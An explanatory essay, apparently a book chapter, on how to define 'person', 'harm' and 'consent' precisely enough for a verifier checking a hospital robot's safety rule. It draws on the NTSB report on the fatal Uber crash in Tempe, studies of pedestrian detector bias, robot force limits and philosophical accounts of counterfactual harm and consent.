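Suppose the hospital decides that the rule protects living human beings. The robot has no sensor that detects them directly, so it relies on labels and tracking. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how these can fail.

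On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash without ever labelling her a pedestrian.

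The software could label an object a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from the object's past positions and a typical goal for its label. A vehicle's typical goal was to continue along its lane. The software gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions, so it had only one position left and couldn't work out which way the object was moving.

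| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
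| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

For about four seconds, the software predicted either that Herzberg was standing still or that she was travelling along the next lane, when she was walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

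Labelling Herzberg a pedestrian might not have been enough to protect her. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured speed, and only while it kept labelling them pedestrians. The NTSB attributes the failure to recognise Herzberg to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. So the software's "pedestrian" included an assumption about where pedestrians are. Similarly, a hospital robot designed on the assumption that patients are in beds or chairs might mistake a patient who has slid to the floor for a pile of laundry.

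After the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. Both when the delay began and when it ended, preventing the crash would have taken harder braking than the system allowed. In that situation, the system was designed to give an alert and slow the car gradually instead of braking as hard as possible. The operator, who had been looking down towards a mobile phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

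The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

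After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

If a nurse pulls a blanket over a sleeping patient, a robot may change its label from "person" to "bedding", even though the object is the same. The robot should keep treating it as a possible person until it has good evidence that the bed is empty. Sometimes the robot will be careful around an empty bed because the patient slipped out unseen. This approach also doesn't help with a patient who arrives on the ward already covered.

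### Whom detectors miss

Pedestrian detectors find some people less reliably than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Faster R-CNN missed the fewest children, but it still missed 26% of them, compared with 5% of adults.

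The sample contained just 591 children, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Height probably explains part of it, since children take up fewer pixels. The average gaps by gender and skin tone were small, at 1.2 and 0.4 percentage points, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

How often a detector misses a person also depends on posture and on which body parts are hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. On average, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs held together, who were mostly standing still, than for people with bent or parted legs. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by about 21 points, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 for part of the head. Street data are therefore a poor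 guide to a hospital, where a patient in bed usually has both legs under a blanket.

People lying down are also rare in the training data. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) cites an estimate that about 85% of the people in COCO, a standard image collection, are upright. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026), researchers trained search-and-rescue detectors with and without examples of people lying down. Without those examples, most detectors' overall scores fell only modestly, but scores for people lying down fell almost to zero. A hospital that checked only the overall score could easily approve a detector that hardly ever detects a patient in bed.

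Rare postures such as crouching also make people look smaller, which might explain why detectors miss them. To check this, *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) used 968 computer-generated people. Changing only their postures cut the share that a detector found by about 17 percentage points. In a smaller comparison of people who appeared equally tall in the image, the gap shrank but remained. Radar can also miss people. In *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026), the manufacturer's standard processing detected a person lying still on the floor in one example frame but missed the same person in another.

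The evidence on wheelchair users is mixed. *Disability Representations* (2024) cites earlier work in which leading detection models found people with disabilities less often than other people. But Sharma, Hade and Tian got the opposite result when they trained five detectors on images that included many people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. In their paper, *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, the detectors scored 0.61 to 0.68 for people with disabilities and 0.37 to 0.48 for adults in no vulnerable group, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed people, false alarms and wrong categories. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the aids' regular shapes may help.

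Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, found a similar pattern with students acting as users of mobility aids. Their best detector scored 72% for people alone in wheelchairs, 44% for pedestrians without aids and 9% for people with canes. The detectors often confused cane users with ordinary pedestrians, who are still persons under the robot's rule, so the low score for canes is less alarming than it looks. Neither experiment measured how often a detector without this special training misses a wheelchair user, but both suggest that a hospital could fix much of the problem by training the detector on its own patients.

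Liu and colleagues also had to decide where one object ends and the next begins. For a person pushing someone in a wheelchair, they draw one box around the pusher, one around the seated person and one around the whole group. The hospital has to make the same choice. If it counts the wheelchair as part of the person, then bumping a wheel counts as touching a person.

### The threshold that the word does not contain

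A detector gives each box a score between 0 and 1. Somebody has to pick a cut-off, as with the care robot's clothing scores, because the word "person" doesn't determine one.

The choice of cut-off strongly affects how many people a detector misses. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.75, the miss rate rose from 7% to 61% for the detector ALFNet and from 1.2% to 10.8% for Cascade R-CNN. An engineer who picks 0.5 because it is a round number is also deciding, probably without noticing, how many people the rule will fail to protect.

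A more principled choice starts from the costs. Let p be the probability that x is a person. Count a needless stop as a cost of 1 and missing a person as a cost of k. Carrying on then costs kp on average, and stopping costs 1 − p, because a stop is needless only when nobody is there. The robot should stop when

kp > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1 / (1 + k)

If missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop (an invented figure), the robot should stop once the probability that the object is a person exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001. With a ratio of 10, the threshold would be about 0.09.

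The lower threshold causes many needless stops. Suppose the robot passes 2,000 objects a day that each have a 0.2% chance of being a person (these figures are also invented). It stops for all of them, and about four are people. By the hospital's own figures this is worthwhile, because four misses would be as bad as 4,000 needless stops, and the robot makes only about 1,996. But a robot that stops 2,000 times a day will deliver very little. The hospital would have to admit that it doesn't consider a miss as bad as 1,000 needless stops, or buy sensors that are better at telling people from pillows. Uber's one-second delay was also meant to reduce needless stops.

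The threshold also depends on the rule. In the medicine rule, missing a patient may cost only 20 times as much as a wasted trip (invented again), since a nurse will probably notice. That gives a threshold of about 0.05. An object with a 1% chance of being a person would then count as one for touching but not for medicine. It's therefore better to keep the cut-off out of the dictionary entry for Person, and give each rule its own:

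PossPerson(x, t) := the probability that x is a living human being, given everything the robot has observed up to time t, exceeds 1 / (1 + k)

This definition counts undecided cases, such as a patient whose death no doctor has confirmed, as living. "Everything the robot has observed" includes the object's history, so the rule still protects a patient who has been covered by a blanket. But "never" is now a weaker guarantee, because the proof holds even though the rule doesn't protect someone to whom the robot assigns a 0.0005 probability of being a person.

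The formula also requires a probability, but a detector's score of 0.001 doesn't mean that one such object in a thousand is a person. The engineers therefore have to check scores against objects they already know to be people or not. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the objects the robot dismisses is a person, staff would have to examine a random sample of about 3,000 of them and find no people. If nearly all of those were trolleys and pillows, the sample would provide little evidence about covered beds, which staff would have to sample separately.

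No threshold helps with a person the detector doesn't propose. With the threshold at zero, ALFNet still missed 7% of pedestrians, because none of its boxes fitted them well enough. The rule begins "for every object x", and x ranges only over objects in the world model. That model represents a patient without a box as empty space, which the robot may drive through, rather than as a possible person. So the model should include an object for any occupied space that the robot can't identify, and treat that object as a possible person until something rules that out.

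## Harm: compared with what, measured how, and above what threshold

In the robot's dictionary, Harm(r, x) means that x is worse off because of what the robot did. The entry doesn't specify what to compare x's condition with or how much worse off x has to be, and the robot's world model has no variable for pain. Factory engineers had a similar problem when robots began working outside safety fences. They solved part of it by limiting how hard a robot may press on each part of a person's body.

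### Force and pressure limits

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization for robots that share a workspace with people. It treats any unintended contact as a hazard, which must not stress the body beyond the onset of pain, and it rules out even slight injuries, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. It lists limits for 29 places on the body. In the notation of the robot's dictionary, "do not hurt the worker" becomes "never Overload", where

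Overload(r, x) := at some place b on x's body, the robot's force exceeds F_b or its pressure exceeds p_b

Pressure and force have separate limits because a sharp corner hurts at a force that a padded arm can apply without pain. Behrens and Pliske show in *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) that the permitted force for a small contact area A is the pressure limit p_b × A, and that it stops rising once the area is large enough for it to reach the force limit F_b. With invented limits of 100 newtons per square centimetre and 150 newtons, a corner of 0.2 square centimetres could press with 20 newtons. A pad of 10 square centimetres could press with 150 newtons, although the pressure would be only 15 newtons per square centimetre. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for manufacturers from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), explains that the force limit still matters for soft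 parts because they can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over.

Many of the pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, which DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises. The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A machine pressed a rounded plunger, 14 by 14 millimetres, against each of the 29 places. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second until the volunteer pressed a button to signal that the pressure had become painful (DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the apparatus).

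| Place | One in ten felt pain by | Half felt pain by | Nine in ten felt pain by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 9 newtons | 15 newtons | 26 newtons |
| Pad of the index finger (weaker hand) | 35 newtons | 58 newtons | 102 newtons |

To turn these measured pain thresholds into limits, someone has to decide how many people a force at the limit may hurt. A force of 15 newtons on the jaw would have hurt half the volunteers, and even 9 newtons would have hurt a tenth of them. The tests caused only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements.

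DGUV considers the thresholds safe for healthy people but warns against simply applying them to sick people. The study included no children, patients or people over 66. An 80-year-old on blood thinners may bruise under a load that a metalworker hardly notices, and a patient under anaesthetic can't press a button. DGUV's guide for manufacturers doesn't cover medical robots.

Even for factory workers, Behrens and Pliske write, most of the limits in the first edition were provisional, because the committee had no complete set of verified ones. Behrens's institute, Fraunhofer IFF, therefore ran three more studies between 2015 and 2019. In some of them, a pendulum struck volunteers who wore sleep masks and headphones so that they couldn't brace themselves. The physicians involved ruled out any test on the neck muscle, since a load there might disturb nearby nerves that control vital functions.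 Fraunhofer IFF (2019) notes in its slides that the rules did not allow impacts to the head and neck.

The limits also depend on a measuring device. According to DGUV, testers fix a sensor in place behind a spring that imitates the body part, with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for a hand and 10 for an abdomen. They distinguish clamping, where the load persists, from bumping, where the person can move away. So the standard grounds "painful" in a sensor reading that a laboratory can check.

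DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes a plan to put verified limits into ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot installations. In *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*, the Danish Technological Institute offers to test the complete application (the robot, its tool and the workpiece) under the 2025 edition of that standard, against the values in ISO/TS 15066. Testing the complete application is sensible for the hospital too, because a smooth robot arm may be carrying a tray with sharp corners.

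Overload is easy to add to the robot's world model, which already has a variable for contact force and needs only the area and place of each contact. But it is a poor substitute for Harm, because a robot may kill a patient without touching anyone if it delivers the wrong medicine, and may prevent a broken hip by grabbing a falling patient hard enough to exceed the limit for the forearm. To tell these cases apart, the engineers have to compare what happened to the patient with what would have happened otherwise.

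### Comparing two treatments

Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula. With c for the circumstances, the harm done by action a when it leads to outcome y is

h(a, c, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, c, y) × max{0, U(ā, c, y*) − U(a, c, y)}

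where the sum runs over every possible outcome y*. U is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The action ā is the default, for example giving no treatment, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced. For each y*, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, and multiplies it by the probability of y* given what actually happened. The "max" replaces negative amounts with zero, so a likely gain can't cancel a possible loss.

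Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. For 100 patients, with survival worth 1 and death worth 0:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cured | 60 | 80 |
| Unaffected, and survive anyway | 20 | 0 |
| Unaffected, and die of the disease | 20 | 0 |
| Killed by the treatment | 0 | 20 |
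| **Survivors** | **80** | **80** |
| Died, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Survived, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |

Treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment, so its expected harm is 0. Of the 20 patients whom Treatment 2 kills, half would have survived the disease, so its expected harm is 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 for Treatment 2. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

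An agent that only maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments, although Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. They propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. They tried this on a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials, with a zero dose as the default. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most, a lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% but the effect on symptoms by only 2%.

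### What a table of probabilities leaves out

The example is a problem for the kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues define, which returns probabilities for what happens next. For a patient with this disease, it returns "survives, 0.8; dies, 0.2" for both treatments. No formula can turn identical entries into a harm of 0 for one treatment and 0.1 for the other. Engineers therefore can't express this predicate in a model that holds only outcome probabilities, however accurate the probabilities are.

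The engineers need a structural causal model, which computes each outcome with a fixed function of the action, the circumstances and background factors such as the patient's genes. To find out what would have happened under another action, they keep the background factors as they were, change the action and compute the outcome again. They could get the same result from the original kind of world model by adding the background factors to its state, so that each state determines how the patient responds to each treatment.

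Richens and colleagues prove that we can't in general avoid this work by penalising bad treatments directly, for example by scoring a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1. For any score that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, under mild conditions, the probabilities of the outcomes can change in a way that makes the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change.

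Penalising risk doesn't work either. In another of their examples, an AI system manages Alice's $80 investment and finds a trade certain to add $10 to her return. A risk-averse agent never makes that trade. It treats market swings as if it had caused them, so it prefers to shrink or cancel the investment.

### Can trial data reveal this kind of harm?

Each patient in a trial gets only one of the treatments, so nobody sees what would have happened under the other. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) points out that trials therefore can't generally determine how many patients a treatment has harmed in the counterfactual sense. Trials only set limits on the number.

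In the example, a trial of either treatment would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. This result is consistent with any harm from 0, if everyone who would have survived untreated also survived with treatment, to 0.2, if everyone who died would otherwise have lived. The exact figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the description of how each treatment works, plus the assumption that Treatment 2 is equally likely to kill people whether or not they would have survived without it.

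Sarvet and Stensrud define an alternative, interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if it lowers the patient's expected utility, given the relevant facts known about them. Neither treatment does so here. This predicate needs only outcome probabilities, so engineers can express it in the simpler world model, and a trial can check it.

They also warn that policies designed to avoid counterfactual harm will in general lead to more deaths. As an invented example, suppose a third treatment saves 78% of patients and never kills anyone who would have survived. With λ set to 1, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the third treatment scores 0.78. The agent therefore picks the third treatment, and two more patients in every hundred die than under Treatment 2. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the counterfactual approach "dangerously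 misguided".

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that researchers can learn more about individuals by combining trials with data on people who chose their own treatment. In one of their examples, the trial data alone are compatible with no counterfactual harm among men, but the combined data imply that 21% of the men would die if treated and live if not.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, accept the 21% but show that a simpler comparison also reveals the harm. The drug raised the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would have declined it and lowered the rate by the same amount among men who would have chosen it. They prove that when the treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no, the two approaches always detect harm in the same cases, provided both use the patients' own preferences.

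This is a strong result about detection, and it is practical because a hospital can ask patients what they would choose. But it doesn't make the two treatments in the earlier example equivalent, because Treatment 2 still kills ten people who would have lived, even if no trial can identify them.

An upper limit may be enough for a safety rule. Richens and colleagues describe how to calculate one when the causal model is unknown, and the robot's dictionary could use that limit for PossHarm. The rule would then be safe but crude, because both treatments would get the same upper limit of 0.2.

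The objection also matters less for some of the robot's actions than for others. If the robot pushes a trolley into a knee, engineers can rerun the simulation from the same state with the robot standing still and get a fairly reliable answer from mechanics. They can't simulate a patient's reaction to a drug as reliably. The hospital could reasonably use counterfactual harm for collisions and interventionist harm for medicines.

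### When the comparison goes round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, a reply that shares its main title with the paper by Richens and colleagues, raise a different problem. They invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active:

- With no treatment, one-sixth die and five-sixths still have latent tuberculosis.
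- With strong antibiotics, half develop an extensively drug-resistant form, and half recover with side effects.
- With weak antibiotics, five-sixths develop a less resistant form, and one-sixth recover without side effects.

They rank the outcomes from worst to best as death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent infection, cure with side effects and cure without them. Under this ranking, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, but weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds worse off than no treatment. A hospital that switched whenever the new option helped at least as many patients as it hurt would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which hurt more patients than they help compared with no treatment.

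This happens because the hospital counts patients without weighing how much each one gains or loses, and because it changes the baseline after each switch. If it always used "no treatment" as the baseline, each option would have a single score and the circle would disappear. Richens and colleagues' formula also weighs the size of each loss. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which can't produce a circle, but the ranking then depends on the numbers someone assigns to the outcomes. They give two scales that put the outcomes in the same order. On one, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment last, and the other reverses the ranking.

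### The default decides the verdict

A comparative definition of harm needs a default to compare against. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *Quantifying Harm* to using "no treatment" as the default, because a doctor who never treats anyone would then harm nobody. Similarly, if the default on the ward is that the robot stands still, a robot that always stands still can't harm anyone, even if a patient is lying on the floor beside it.

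Using clinical guidelines as the default fails in a different way. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the prescription followed the guidelines, it was the default action, so the harm is zero by definition. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern think the doctor clearly did harm the patient, although by accident.

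They therefore replace the default action with a default utility d, a level of wellbeing that the person could fairly expect. On their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** the outcome is worse for the person than d.
- **H2:** the event, rather than some alternative event, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if a third condition, H3, also holds: the alternative event would not in fact have led to something even worse.

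H2 uses a refined test of causation because the simple one fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so by the simple test the heart attack didn't harm him. The refined test can hold some facts fixed, including the fact that the cannonball didn't kill Batman. With that fact fixed, he survives without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

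Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will reach it within 8 seconds. Its standard procedure gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the vehicle and injured him far more severely. Beckers and colleagues set Bob's utility at 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle.

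Let d be 1, on the view that Bob could expect to get home unhurt. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, we imagine that the car doesn't steer into the fence but still doesn't hit the vehicle. Bob would then be unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury. H3 fails because, without the artificial condition that the car doesn't hit the vehicle, doing nothing would have led to the worse crash. The car therefore harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

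Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved round the vehicle. If the model includes alerting him as an option, and Bob is right about his driving, that option leads to no injury and the harm is strict. With d set to 0.5, H1 fails and there is no harm. The manufacturer might defend that value as the best that a car following this procedure could achieve.

| Definition | Compared with | Did the car harm Bob? |
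|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Default action: do nothing | No |
| Richens and colleagues | Default action: alert Bob, who avoids the crash | Yes, by 0.5 |
| Beckers and colleagues | d = 1; the car can only steer or do nothing | Yes, but not strictly |
| Beckers and colleagues | d = 1; the car can also alert Bob | Yes, strictly |
| Beckers and colleagues | d = 0.5 | No |

The physical events are the same in every row. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about. By the same reasoning, they say, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The flexibility is useful for analysing arguments, but a verifier needs one value of d, and the choice of that value largely determines the verdict.

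The default can also determine which treatment a patient gets. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues compare a medicine that keeps a patient stable, at a utility of 0.5, with an operation that either cures the patient or, rarely, kills them. Suppose the risk of death is 1% (an invented figure). If the default d is 1 (full health), the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the operation causes an expected harm of 0.01, so the operation is less harmful. If the patient has become used to the medicine and d is 0.5, their body is no different, but the medicine is now less harmful because it causes no harm and the operation causes an expected harm of 0.005.

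They also reanalyse the two treatments for the deadly disease, with a cure as the default. Of 100 patients given Treatment 2, it harms all 20 that it kills. Of 100 given Treatment 1, it harms 16 of the 20 who die, because Treatment 2 would have cured them. On the same assumptions, giving 100 patients no treatment would harm 46, since 50 would die and all but four of those would have been cured by at least one of the treatments. Under the default of Richens and colleagues, Treatment 2 harms 10 patients, and Treatment 1 and no treatment harm none.

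### How likely, and how bad

Even once harm is defined, a rule that the robot must never cause it needs thresholds. Almost anything the robot does carries some tiny risk of hurting someone, so a rule against any chance of harm would stop it moving. The hospital has to set a maximum probability of harm and a minimum size below which a loss doesn't count. Some AI statutes also set thresholds of this kind, in numbers of casualties or amounts of damage.

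People don't apply one threshold consistently. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death. Most people seem to accept that risk if it comes from driving to buy headache tablets, but not if it comes from poisonous gas. Beckers and colleagues suggest weighting probabilities to reflect this, so that a familiar risk counts for less than its actual size and a frightening new one for more. Such weighting describes people's reactions well, but it would be a strange basis for a hospital's rule. Patients might fear a robot more than a porter at first, and the permitted risk would rise as they got used to the robot.

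Adding up harms across patients also hides how they are distributed. A route through the ward that gives each of a hundred patients a 1% chance of a bruise has the same expected harm as one that is certain to bruise the patient by the door. Beckers and colleagues would add a penalty when a group identified in advance bears much more than the average harm. The robot's rule already offers some protection because it applies to each person separately.

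### Doing without the word

Bradley, who came up with the cannonball example, takes the more radical view, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that other, better-behaved notions should replace it. He considers its most serious problems to be the waiting second cause and the difference between harming someone and merely failing to benefit them. Beckers and colleagues believe they have solved the first with their test of causation and the second with the default utility, though the second solution is only as good as the choice of d.

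Engineers can follow Bradley's advice, and do without a theory of harm, if they can replace the word "harm" with several narrower predicates that together cover what the hospital cares about. Overload is one such predicate, and "the medicine arrived more than 30 minutes late" could be another.

One proposal along these lines is to forbid crossing boundaries instead of forbidding harm. A person's skin separates their inside from their surroundings, and many of the worst things that one agent can do to another involve breaking through it. Write I for the state of the inside, B for the boundary, E for the surroundings and I′ for the inside a moment later. An intact boundary then satisfies

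P(I′ | I, B, E) = P(I′ | I, B)

Given the state of the inside and the boundary, knowing the surroundings does not improve predictions of what the inside will do next. A needle breaks this condition because the contents of the syringe affect the body directly.

David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed a hypothesis under which such rules would be enough for a limited purpose. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions) holds that some set of conditions that people can understand would make an existential catastrophe from AI very unlikely if AI systems kept to them. If it is true, nobody would first have to write down everything that humans value. Boundaries are a candidate for those conditions.

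The condition is very attractive to a verifier because it needs no default, no utility scale and no comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so engineers can express it with ordinary outcome probabilities. But it leaves out much of what people mean by harm. Supporters accept that it doesn't cover illnesses such as cancer, which develops inside the boundary. Excluding ordinary cancer is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI.

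A boundary rule is much harder to accept on a ward. It would miss a robot's failure to deliver insulin, which crosses no boundary, and it would count every operation as harm. The hospital would still need its medicine rule to cover the insulin, and consent to permit the surgery. It would also need thresholds, since heat, sound and germs all enter the body. A boundary rule would therefore add little to the hospital's existing touching clause and force limits.

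### The robot's entry for harm

The hospital can now replace its placeholder for Harm with two narrower predicates. All the choices and figures here are invented.

| Predicate | What it names | Designation or definition | Undecided cases and known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload(r, x) | Relation | Definition: the robot's force or pressure on some part of x's body exceeds the ward's limit for that part, set at half the level at which one healthy volunteer in ten felt pain. Any contact with the neck counts | Nobody has tested these limits on patients. Frail patients may need lower ones |
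| WorseOff(r, x) | Comparison | Definition: x scores at least one point lower on the ward's ten-point wellbeing scale than if a trained porter had been in the robot's place | The porter is a simulation. The scale omits fear and embarrassment. Reactions to a correctly delivered drug don't count, because the porter would have delivered it too |
| PossHarm(r, x) | Relation | Definition: Overload(r, x) holds, or the chance of WorseOff(r, x) could exceed one in 100,000 | Catching a patient who is falling |

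The world model needs new variables for wellbeing and for the area and location of each contact, and it needs a model of how a porter behaves. It must also hold background factors fixed when the engineers replace the robot with the porter. With the porter as the default, the robot now does harm if it stands still beside a patient on the floor, because a porter would have called for help.

PossHarm does not settle the case of the falling patient because its two parts conflict. If the robot can catch her only by gripping her arm harder than the limit allows, catching her is an Overload, but letting her fall leaves her worse off than she would have been with a porter. Both actions break the robot's rule, so the verifier will find no permitted action. The staff could add an exception that allows an Overload when it prevents a greater loss, but they would then have to decide how to weigh bruises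 against a broken hip.

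## Consent: a state of mind, an act or an entry in a record

The staff could ask patients on admission whether the robot may catch them if they fall. A yes would satisfy the rule's clause on touching but not its clause on harm, which makes no exception for people who agreed. The yes would also never expire under the current dictionary. The dictionary does not specify whether Agree refers to what the patient wanted, what she said or what somebody entered in a record. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act, and their accounts need different variables in the world model.

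### Three philosophical accounts

On the first account, consent is a state of mind. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty 2019) lists several versions of this account for sexual consent. Heidi Hurd holds that people consent by intending that the act take place, and Peter Westen that they consent by acquiescing in it. Larry Alexander requires an intention to give up any complaint about the act, and Kimberly Ferzan requires a decision that it is "ok with me". On all these versions, telling the other person is useful but only reports a change that has already happened.

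On the second account, consent is an act, such as saying yes or holding out an arm. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers cites Alan Wertheimer as defending this account and opposing the other two.

The third account requires both a state of mind and an act. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, lists Joseph Raz, Seana Shiffrin and David Owens among those who think a person must form the mental state and communicate it. Victor Tadros accepts an attempt to communicate in place of communication. Renzo puts Wertheimer in this group too, so the border between the second and third accounts isn't sharp. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, attribute the third account to Dougherty. Dougherty himself says that valid consent always requires public behaviour, and that it requires communication when the stakes are high.

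| Account | Variable the world model needs | Patient who wants a lift but says nothing | Patient who says yes but privately objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | A hidden mental state | Consents | Doesn't consent |
| Act | An observable event | Doesn't consent | Consents |
| Both | Both of these | Doesn't consent | Doesn't consent |

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, finds a weakness in each of the simple accounts. The attitude account doesn't explain how a private decision can give somebody else permission. The act account has trouble with slips, such as when a patient says yes to a question she misheard.

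Tadros argues that consenting requires trying to communicate. If you have a duty not to touch someone, touching them is not among the options you may consider. They consent by restoring that option, and they can't intend to do that without trying to tell you. Renzo replies with the case of a father who watches through a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car. The father can't contact his son, but decides to let him have the money so that he won't become a thief. Renzo thinks the father has consented, because people value the power to decide whether others wrong them. He calls this consent defective, though, because full consent also requires the recipient to be sensitive to the giver's state of mind.

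For a robot, that sensitivity would be a property of its policy. The robot must touch willing patients and be disposed not to touch unwilling ones. A robot that lifts everybody would fail this test even if it happened to meet only willing patients and so touched nobody against their will.

If consent is a state of mind, the world model needs a hidden variable for it, say Willing(x, a, t), which no sensor reads directly. Engineers then need probabilities linking that variable to things the robot can observe. Suppose, for illustration, that one in fifty patients who say yes to being lifted doesn't want it. When the robot relies on a yes, a verifier then can't guarantee more than a 98% probability that the patient is willing, however well the robot hears. If consent is an act, the only errors come from misjudging what the patient said or did, so the guarantee can be stronger, but it guarantees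 something less valuable if the patient was only being polite.

The act account also doesn't settle which acts count as consent. *Permissive consent* (2016), which rejects all three accounts, holds that people can give consent through many kinds of behaviour, not only speech. For example, a patient who rolls up her sleeve for the blood-pressure cuff has probably consented to having her blood pressure taken.

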